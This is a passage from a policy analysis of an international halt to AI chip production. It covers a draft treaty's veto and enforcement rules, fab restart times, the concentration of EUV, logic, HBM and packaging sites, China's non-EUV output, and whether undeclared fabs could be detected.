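An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, oversees the agency. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. Under Article VI, a plant without adequate tracking must stop until the agency approves its tracking, and either country could veto that approval. The Council must agree to any annual cap on production, so either country could prevent one. A complete halt would amount to a cap of zero, which both countries would have to accept. The draft would also need rewriting, because its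 cap is meant to leave room for some production.

Article VI also restricts trade. Countries inside the agreement could normally sell one another AI chips, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent. The Council would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The agency would normally refuse to allow sales of either chips or equipment to outsiders. If Anyone Builds It explains that equipment is treated more strictly because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built up its own factories and then withdrew could keep making chips for many years.

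Al Ramiah and colleagues instead propose limiting how many chips are made. Governments would give each domestic manufacturer a production quota, coordinated through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". A company would need a licence to make high-performance chips above set thresholds, and would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof log. They compare this system to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on estimates of legitimate need, and to the oil producers' cartel OPEC. They also mention a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less, which suggests that governments might pay chipmakers for lost output.

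The drug comparison is better than the OPEC one because a national regulator has power over drug companies. OPEC's members are sovereign states, and they have often pumped more oil than their quotas allowed. The paper's examples of countries that would set quotas are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They don't include China, which the Institute's draft makes one of two founding decision-makers. But quotas have a practical advantage over Article VI for a full halt, because governments could set them at zero and later raise them without designing a new system.

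### What idling does to a fab

Some of a fab's equipment has to keep running even when the fab is making no chips. Fans have to push air through filters, pumps have to hold a vacuum in the machines, and very pure water has to keep moving through the pipes because bacteria grow in it when it stands. In February 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, during a winter storm. The building was intact and the staff were available, but the fab did not return to normal until about the end of March, and the interruption affected roughly 70,000 wafers.

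A long halt would also disperse the workforce. A fab's productivity depends heavily on its engineers' experience of which small adjustments reduce defects, and written instructions capture only part of that experience. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of skilled people will limit the growth of AI chip manufacturing over the next decade. They studied expansion, but the same shortage would slow a restart if experienced engineers had retired or changed industry. Some might also take jobs in countries outside the agreement.

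How long a restart would take depends mostly on what state the factories were in:

- **The line has been making other chips.** In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that restarting the supply chain for the H20 would take nine months, according to OODAloop's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. TSMC's fabs had been running the whole time. Most of the nine months is the ordinary production time for a batch of chips, plus the wait for a free line.
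- **The plant is idle but staffed and maintained.** Engineers would have to test and adjust the machines again before starting wafers. A year to the first finished chips is a reasonable guess, though nobody has tried this with a leading-edge fab after a stop of several years.
- **The machines are gone.** Intel put up the building for its Fab 42 in Arizona by about 2013 and then left it without equipment. When the company decided in 2017 to complete the plant, it expected to need three to four years, and production began in 2020. Anyone ordering EUV machines after a halt might also have to wait for ASML to rebuild its own production.

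Nvidia's experience also shows that existing inventory can cover part of the gap. The company still had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in July 2025, according to OODAloop. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report* says some of the inventory was not yet packaged.

Governments therefore have to choose how well to preserve the factories. Careful maintenance makes it cheaper to resume production legally, but it also shortens breakout time. If TSMC's lines spent the halt making phone processors, Taiwan, or whoever controlled the island, could probably have new AI chips within a year. Once output returned to the 2025 rate, three days of production would equal 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the scale of a cutting-edge training run in August 2025. The Institute estimates that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if governments had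 decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. Breakout time would be far shorter under a halt that let phone-chip production continue.

### Conditions for restarting

The Institute expects its agreement to last decades if necessary, and doubts that five years would be enough. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include an AI safety research field with a years-long record of solving problems, and an established consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. It also lists strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Political leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are sensible, but none comes with a test that negotiators could use to judge when it had been met.

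The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a much clearer trigger for ending its moratorium. It would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation is enacted to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Everyone would know when the moratorium had ended, but Congress could end it with a weak law. An agreement on chips could combine the two approaches by naming an expert body to judge whether specific tests had been met and requiring a political vote after it reported.

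Under the Institute's draft, only the Executive Council would vote. All member countries could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but amendments would take effect only if the United States and China both agreed. Either could therefore prolong the restrictions indefinitely. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose much of the business, would have no vote unless the two founding members admitted them to the Council.

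No draft contains a schedule for releasing output gradually, but the measures already described could be arranged into one. Governments could first allow replacements for failed chips, then permit a small annual increase through quotas, with a review before each rise. If the stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, 10 per cent growth would add 2 million in the first year, on top of replacements. By comparison, the stock tripled in 2025. Deliveries of new lithography machines should resume last, since a machine adds capacity for many years and is hard to take back.

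Negotiators might also want to restrict the early releases to chips with built-in controls on their use. The Institute's draft cites an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Barnett and colleagues give the lowest of their three readiness ratings to checking that new chips contain such controls. Engineers could not make progress on this work during the halt without permission to make test chips.

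### Responses to a violation

If a country suspected that a fab was making banned chips, the Institute's draft would require the accused government to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could then order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

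The procedure could work against a smaller country, but the two most important members, the United States and China, could each block it. Because the Council acts by consensus, either could veto an inspection of a fab on its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets any member take protective action on its own if it has credible evidence of a dangerous violation. That government must explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat is over, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. In a dispute between the United States and China, enforcement would therefore depend on whether one was willing to attack the other's facilities.

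The draft also leaves unclear whether illegal chip production alone would justify an attack. It permits protective action against activities aimed at developing superintelligence, and presumes that aim when someone breaks the limits on training runs, but not when someone produces chips illegally. A government caught with an undeclared production line could say that it only wanted to run existing models for more users. Negotiators would need to settle this in advance, because the point of stopping production is to act before anyone starts training.

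Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on commercial penalties: fines, loss of production licences, exclusion from public contracts and a ban on buying essential tools and materials. These would deter a company such as TSMC, which depends on foreign suppliers, but would be less effective against a government that had ordered the violation and stockpiled spare parts.

A country could also leave openly. The Institute's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The Institute acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. It mentions stronger options, such as moving key facilities to third countries or fitting data centres with switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but leaves them out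 of the draft.

Barnett and colleagues think that one state might, as a last resort, impose a production moratorium on everyone else, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to negotiate. They do not explain how a state would impose it. A state without authority over the fabs in Taiwan and South Korea would have to sabotage the fabs, destroy them or cut off their supply of equipment and materials.

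## Why so few factories can make these chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a production halt is feasible because the world has only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. This is broadly right about companies, but they give governments very different amounts of control. Some would take a decade or more to replace, while others do work that can expand several times over in a few years.

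### Machines and optics

ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography. Canon and Nikon sell only older kinds of lithography machine, which use longer wavelengths of light. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to *Financial performance* in its 2025 annual report. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns. EUV machine sales brought in about €11.6 billion, an average of roughly €240 million each.

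Output of EUV machines is growing quickly. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 per cent for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028, to about 110. By October it was considering a larger increase for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

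ASML depends in turn on the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, so an EUV machine has to steer it with mirrors. Zeiss says that if one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. ASML's *Strategic report* names Zeiss as its sole supplier of optics and says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can build. If Zeiss stopped supplying optics for a prolonged period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, many of which are the only source of a particular part.

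### Processors, packaging and memory

TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers (the 3- to 5-nanometre generations), according to Epoch AI. Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12 per cent of these wafers in 2025. But they used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, and a similar share of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method.

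The four designers needed about 400,000 of these logic wafers in a year, or 33,000 a month, out of a total output of 3.2 to 3.5 million a year. TSMC's largest plants can each process more than 100,000 wafers a month. One such plant could therefore have used a third of its capacity to make the processors for nearly all of the world's leading AI chips in 2025.

This helps the case for a halt, because fabs could stop making AI processors and keep most of their business. But it also means that one medium-sized fab elsewhere could replace the lost production, if its engineers could make the chips well enough.

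AI processors also require few EUV machines. ASML's current standard model can expose 230 wafers an hour. At 60 per cent of that speed, it would make about 1.2 million exposures a year. If each wafer needs fifteen EUV exposures, a reasonable figure for a 5-nanometre process, one machine could handle 80,000 wafers a year and five could handle all 400,000. ASML had sold more than 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. Customers already have many times the number that AI processors require, so a ban on new sales would limit growth but not stop production.

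Packaging and memory are better places to begin a halt, since almost all the output goes into AI chips and phone makers would hardly be affected. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC essentially controls CoWoS packaging capacity. But it has expanded that capacity very fast. It could package between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* forecasts 120,000 to 140,000 for the end of 2026, about nine times the level at the end of 2023.

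TSMC could do this because packaging lines print much coarser patterns than fabs and do not need EUV machines. Even so, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes shortages spreading to packaging equipment, materials and substrates, the small circuit boards beneath the chips. A country with money and experienced engineers could still probably build a packaging industry much sooner than a leading-edge fab. Closing the packaging plants would stop AI chip production quickly, but it would be a weak barrier over a halt of ten or twenty years.

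Memory falls somewhere between the two. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all need full-scale fabs to make the advanced memory chips that they then stack into HBM. The two South Korean companies had about four-fifths of the HBM market in mid-2025, so South Korea would be nearly as important to an agreement as Taiwan. Micron is American but makes most of its HBM in Japan and Taiwan.

### How many sites a halt would have to cover

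The number of relevant factories depends on what the agreement bans. Almost all the processors in the leading AI chips of 2025 came from TSMC's complex in Tainan, and a small share came from its new plant in Phoenix, Arizona. This is consistent with Scher's estimate of about three factories. But if inspectors watched only those, a designer could move its orders to another plant with similar equipment. The table gives a rough count of the main sites outside China, including some that are still starting up.

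| Stage | Company and location | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML: Veldhoven | 1 |
| EUV optics | Zeiss: Oberkochen | 1 |
| Processors at 5 nanometres or below | TSMC: Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung, Phoenix; Samsung: Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek, Taylor; Intel: Hillsboro, Chandler, Leixlip; Rapidus: Chitose | 11 |
| HBM | SK Hynix: Icheon, Cheongju; Samsung: Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek, Cheonan; Micron: Hiroshima, Taichung | 7, two of them already counted |
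| Advanced packaging | TSMC: five or six sites in Taiwan; ASE and Amkor: several more in Taiwan and South Korea | About 10 |

That makes nearly thirty sites in seven jurisdictions: Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Ireland. Some are very large, such as the Tainan complex, which consists of several connected fabs, each with thousands of machines. Thirty is still a manageable number for an international inspectorate, since the International Atomic Energy Agency covers many hundreds of nuclear facilities.

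A low performance threshold would add older fabs to the list. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, just above the American limit of 4,800, and TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process without EUV. Groq's 14-nanometre chip also exceeds the limit. An agreement that used this threshold would have to cover more fabs, probably at least ten, including GlobalFoundries' plant in New York State and Samsung's in Austin. The argument that production depends on a few sites is therefore weaker for the older chips that a low threshold would ban than for the newest ones.

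### Why so few companies remain

The cost of building a fab is a large part of why so few factories can make these chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* collects figures for new leading-edge plants, not adjusted for inflation: about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007, $5 billion in 2010 and more than $9 billion for a TSMC plant in 2012. By 2017, TSMC's next fab was estimated to cost $20 billion. A plant for TSMC's planned "1-nanometre" chips, due in 2028, may cost more than $32 billion.

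This trend is called Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. The law usually states that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. Between 1998 and 2017, the cost of a fab doubled about every five years, and the increase was very uneven. A 2003 article by Ross, quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, points out that the four-year rule implied a fab would cost $10 billion by that year, when fabs cost about $2 billion. Ross also argued that the price of a fab matters less than the value of what it makes. Machines that processed 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s were processing 40 to 50 a decade later.

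High fixed costs favour companies that can keep a plant full. If a $20 billion fab processes 30,000 wafers a month and its owner writes off the cost over five years, the plant and equipment cost about $11,000 per wafer. At half that output, they cost about $22,000 per wafer, more than the roughly $17,000 that analysts thought TSMC was charging for a finished 5-nanometre wafer in 2020. Low wages elsewhere do little to change this. Brown and Linden found in 2005 that labour accounted for less than 10 per cent of costs in fabs using 300-millimetre wafers, the size now in general use.

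Experience also favours the leader. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called the experience curve. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that this fall was about 20 per cent for memory chips. They also found that a company learned three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. If companies learned nothing from each other, a newcomer with an eighth of the leader's cumulative output would be three doublings behind, and its unit cost would be nearly twice as high.

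Experience improves quality too. In the 1940s, engineers building an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had to choose between mass-produced vacuum tubes and expensive types sold for their long life. *Slowing Moore's Law* recounts that they found the tubes made in the largest numbers were often more reliable.

For AI chips, the important measure of quality is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model of yield is

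Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. An H100 has an area of about 8.1 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, typical of a mature process, 44 per cent of the chips are free of defects, or about 27 of the sixty on a wafer. At 0.3, the yield drops to 9 per cent, or about five chips. For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the same change lowers the yield only from 90 to 74 per cent. An inexperienced fab can therefore make usable phone chips long before it can make large AI processors economically. Designers reduce the problem by switching off faulty sections, and Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks active, but the disadvantage remains large.

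A high yield requires expertise as well as the right machines. Samsung started making 3-nanometre chips in June 2022, about six months before TSMC, with equipment from the same suppliers, but so many of the chips were defective that most large customers stayed with TSMC. The necessary knowledge is spread among thousands of engineers, each of whom understands a few of the hundreds of steps. For many years Intel copied its development fab in every new plant, down to minor details of the pipework, because its engineers could not always tell which details affected yield. ASML also says that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and that it usually cannot hire them from other industries.

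Individuals can still take much of this knowledge with them when they change employers. Samsung caught up with TSMC at the 14-nanometre generation after it recruited Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director whom Taiwanese courts later barred from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. But Samsung was already one of the world's largest chipmakers, with the staff and plants to use what he knew.

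### Is concentration fundamental?

Branwen argues that the economies of scale in chipmaking are so large that companies will concentrate production in a few giant fabs for as long as they can. If giant fabs were only slightly cheaper than many small ones, restricting them would lead companies to build smaller fabs in more places. Because the savings are much larger than that, Branwen expects any attempt to spread production out to raise prices and slow progress, which would still serve the goal of slowing AI.

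The history since then mostly supports Branwen. About twenty companies could manufacture at 130 nanometres, the leading generation around 2001. In 2012, only five could manufacture at 22 or 20 nanometres. In 2017, the chief executive of GlobalFoundries estimated that a 5-nanometre fab would cost $14 billion to $18 billion, and the next year the company stopped developing processes more advanced than 14 and 12 nanometres. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now manufacture at 5 nanometres or below in volume.

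Branwen was less accurate about how the industry would cope with the expense. The essay suggests that a single fab might cost $100 billion, after inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s, and it cites models in which companies would stop building better fabs between 2015 and 2025. Neither has happened so far. TSMC's revenue grew from $14 billion in 2010 to about $122 billion in 2025, so a $20 billion fab now costs it about two months' sales. At the start of 2026 it planned to invest at least $52 billion that year, more than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. AI has made TSMC rich enough to keep up with Rock's law, but it has not made it much easier for other companies to enter the market.

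Governments have tried to reverse the trend with subsidies. The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in 2022 and has had the most success. TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020, began volume production there in late 2024 and made the plant's first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025. At that point the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion on the site, which would include six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It expects the site to eventually provide about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Intel has also begun production of its most advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung has built a fab in Texas.

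The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2024 that the United States would have 28 per cent of the world's capacity to make advanced logic chips by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. Even if the forecast proves correct, TSMC will own much of that capacity.

Japan and Europe have made less progress with advanced chips. TSMC's first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, opened in 2024 and makes chips at 12 nanometres and above. Rapidus, a new company with more than ¥1.7 trillion in promised state support, produced its first experimental 2-nanometre transistors in 2025 and aimed to start mass production in 2027. This target is ambitious for a company with no record of making chips in volume.

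In Germany, Intel abandoned a €30 billion project in Magdeburg in 2025 despite an offer of about €10 billion in aid. TSMC's plant in Dresden will make older types of chip. The European Union wants 20 per cent of the world's chip production by 2030, but the European Commission forecasts less than 12 per cent.

Subsidies have therefore moved some production to new countries without creating a proven new producer of advanced chips. Nearly all the new plants are in countries whose participation a halt would require anyway, because their companies supply machines, materials or designs. More importantly, the new plants are changing which governments could stop production alone. In 2022, an order from Taiwan's government could have stopped almost all production of leading AI processors. By the early 2030s, the United States may be able to make the processors, memory and finished modules at home.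 A halt would then require American consent, and Taiwan would have less power to impose or prevent one.

### What accidents reveal

Chip factories are known for being fragile. On 8 December 2010, the voltage on the grid serving one of Toshiba's flash-memory plants in Japan fell for about 0.07 seconds. The plant was back at full operation in two days, but *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that the interruption reduced the plant's output for the quarter by 20 per cent and the world's by 7.5 per cent. Two days is only about 2 per cent of a quarter, so most of the loss must have come from spoiled wafers that already represented weeks of work.

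In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut hit the flash-memory plants that Toshiba shared with Western Digital. It reduced global output for the quarter by an estimated 16 per cent, and the plants took about a month to return to normal.

A company can have a very large share of the market for a material and still be fairly easy to replace. On 4 July 1993, a fire damaged a Sumitomo Chemical plant that produced most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in chip packages (60 per cent in one account and more than 90 per cent in another). Within about four weeks, the average price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. Repairs took over four months, but the industry found plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week. Panic buying seems to have raised prices more than any physical lack of resin did. The shortage lasted until the end of 1995, and one analyst attributes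 its length to other causes.

Recent shocks have done much less damage. On 3 April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, at magnitude 7.2. TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its fab equipment working again within ten hours, and put its losses at about NT$3 billion ($92 million). In January 2025 a smaller earthquake closer to Tainan cost the company about NT$5.3 billion, or 0.14 per cent of its revenue for the year, mostly in scrapped wafers. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the quartz-mining town in North Carolina. The larger of its two mining companies restarted production within about two weeks, and wafer makers had enough quartz in stock to avoid a shortage of chips.

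These cases suggest that a fab loses its unfinished wafers much more easily than its ability to make new ones. A sudden stop can waste months of work, but a well-prepared company recovers within days or weeks if its machines and staff are unharmed.

The October 2011 floods in Thailand caused a much longer interruption, though to hard drives rather than chips. The flooded region had about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity, and shipments took until September 2012 to recover. The storage company Backblaze did not pay its pre-flood price per gigabyte again until September 2013. Branwen had wondered whether research done in the meantime would allow a burst of improvement afterwards, but prices never returned to their old trend. The floods cannot explain all of this, because the leading manufacturers were also merging and demand was shifting away from desktop computers.

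Because fabs are fragile, a host government could easily stop production. A fab needs continuous power, constant deliveries and thousands of specialised staff, and no company could keep all of these going against the government's wishes. Fragility also makes a stop costly to undo, since the owner loses wafers immediately and may lose engineers and customers later.

Neither consequence gives the host a reason to issue the order. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly limit their analysis to technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so their conclusion that a halt is feasible applies only to governments that have already agreed to one. Concentration may even make agreement harder. Taiwan earns a large part of its export income from chips, and many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their fabs helps protect the island from China. Taiwan's government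 could close its fabs within days, but it would give up far more than a country with a small share of the industry.

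## Production outside the agreement: China's own industry and secret factories

China already makes AI chips without EUV machines. Its output is small compared with Nvidia's, but if a halt stopped production everywhere else, Chinese factories would be the world's only source of new chips. China is therefore the hardest test of the claim that nobody outside an agreement could produce these chips in quantity for years.

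### What China makes without EUV

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chipmaker and the main manufacturer of processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Its fabs print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about fourteen times that of EUV. The best DUV machines, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Even so, a single exposure cannot place lines as close together as a 7-nanometre chip requires. Engineers therefore split the densest layers into several patterns and print them one after another, each in the gaps left by the last. Every extra pass takes time, must align to within a few nanometres and can introduce defects.

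Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 showed higher density than before but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals achieve (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). TrendForce has described SMIC's older N+2 process as the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes.

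Low yield is a serious problem for large AI processors. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone processors work, at a size of 137 square millimetres. By the yield formula given earlier, that implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, so only 12 per cent of processors of 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei apparently used smaller processors in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, to reduce this problem. The chip contains two processors of about 400 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 910C, from 2025, contains two of about 665. At the same defect rate, the smaller size raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent.

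Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Memory largely determines the mix:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

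Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

Huawei has done better than some analysts expected. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues predicted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that without more foreign HBM it could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. They considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei put slower memory in half its chips anyway and designed those chips for the stage of inference that processes the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed. Forecasts that a missing component will stop Chinese production should allow for this kind of substitution.

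SMIC could make far more AI processors than Huawei has memory for. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 140 processors of the Ascend 950's size. If 35 per cent work, each wafer gives about 50 processors, enough for 25 two-processor chips. Each chip has about half an H100's speed, so a wafer yields roughly 12 H100-equivalents before packaging losses. A tenth of SMIC's 2026 capacity could then produce about 860,000 H100-equivalents a year, close to Huawei's whole output.

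Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the rest. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats wafers as the more immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia. This may well be true of smaller designers, even though Huawei's limit is memory. Cambricon, the best established of them, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that to make that many, SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers.

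China's chipmaking capacity is growing quickly. According to TrendForce, SMIC added capacity for about 50,000 large wafers a month in 2025 across all its processes and expected to add roughly 40,000 more in 2026. TrendForce also reports that Hua Hong, which used to make only older kinds of chip, is moving into advanced production under government pressure. Inspectors would therefore have to cover Chinese companies besides SMIC.

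### Chinese memory and the EUV project

Chinese chip designers relied on foreign HBM for years. They bought about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Governments that announced a production halt in advance could expect a similar rush.

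Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main domestic supplier is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. It was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and is forecast to use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. A much more optimistic scenario for Chinese memory gives 12 million to 18 million in 2030, compared with about 13 million produced worldwide in 2025.

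Huawei now expects to launch its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Huawei may not produce the chip in large volumes by then, and memory supply would limit production in any case.

Progress on EUV is much slower. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype 15-watt EUV light source. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade.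 One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export restrictions are pointless.

A separate project in Shenzhen has gone further. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described China's EUV effort as a prototype that had produced no chips. Epoch AI expects no useful Chinese EUV machines before 2030.

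### Why a halt would need China's agreement

In a halt without China, Huawei would keep making chips while Nvidia made none, though Huawei's output is now tiny compared with Nvidia's. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would add the equivalent of 100,000 H100s about every six weeks, as many as a cutting-edge training run used in August 2025. Other countries would be unlikely to keep their factories closed for long while their main rival's stock of chips grew.

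Foreign pressure has not persuaded China to give up its chip industry. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that China's drive for self-sufficiency did not appear to change when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say stricter rules give Beijing a further incentive to develop its own chips. SMIC also has little need for foreign customers. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the company made 90.8 per cent of its sales in China in the third quarter of 2026.

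The Dutch government could not stop SMIC by controlling ASML's sales, because SMIC already owns the DUV machines it uses. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 to China and that this machine is good enough for 7-nanometre-class chips.

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has also begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. James puts the output at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Even five machines a year could matter, because AI chips need few wafers. If each machine ran at half the speed of ASML's, or about 720,000 exposures a year, and each wafer needed 50 exposures, five machines could process 72,000 wafers a year, enough for about 860,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that the machines are accurate enough for repeated patterning at 7 nanometres, which nobody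 outside China has shown. If they are, the machines made in one year would support chip production on Huawei's scale.

A joint cut-off by every foreign toolmaker would do much more damage. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in October 2024, argued that the United States could block the sale and servicing of all equipment with any American content. It expected this to leave existing Chinese fabs badly handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. Nobody has tested that figure, and Chinese companies have since stockpiled foreign machines and taken others apart to copy them. Japan and the Netherlands would also have to cooperate or submit to American rules. Such a cut-off might slow Chinese production severely, but inspectors would not have the access they need to confirm a halt unless China signed the agreement.

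### Could a country hide a fab?

Even if China and the other producers signed, one of them might build a factory in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt.

The physical scale of commercial fabs supports this view. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes an Intel fab with 400,000 square feet of cleanroom, about five football pitches. To build another, Intel excavated 875,000 cubic yards of earth, used some 45,000 tons of steel and brought in a crane that took about 250 truckloads to deliver. A fab can contain more than 40 miles of pipes for very pure water. It also needs hundreds of specialised machines, regular deliveries of unusual gases and chemicals, and thousands of trained staff, any of whom might reveal its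 existence.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that governments look for undeclared fabs with national technical means, chiefly spy satellites and intercepted communications. A large excavation is easy to see from orbit. Electricity use is a weaker clue because a large industrial country has many sites that use as much power as a fab. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts one fab's demand at 55 to 65 megawatts, roughly that of a data centre with 45,000 H100s.

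A secret fab could also be much smaller than a commercial one. At 12 H100-equivalents per wafer, a line processing 5,000 wafers a month would make about 720,000 a year. It might need a tenth of a large fab's floor space and could fit inside an existing factory, so there would be no excavation to photograph. The owner would not care about a high cost per chip. But a small line would still need nearly every type of machine that a large one does, and its engineers would have fewer wafers to learn from. Machine purchases and staff are therefore better clues than the building.

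### What outsiders learned about Huawei's fabs

Huawei has come closest to testing whether chip factories can be hidden. After American sanctions cut it off from foreign manufacturers, it began to assemble a network of fabs nominally owned by other companies. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala mapped part of this network in October 2024 using satellite images, company records and equipment sales.

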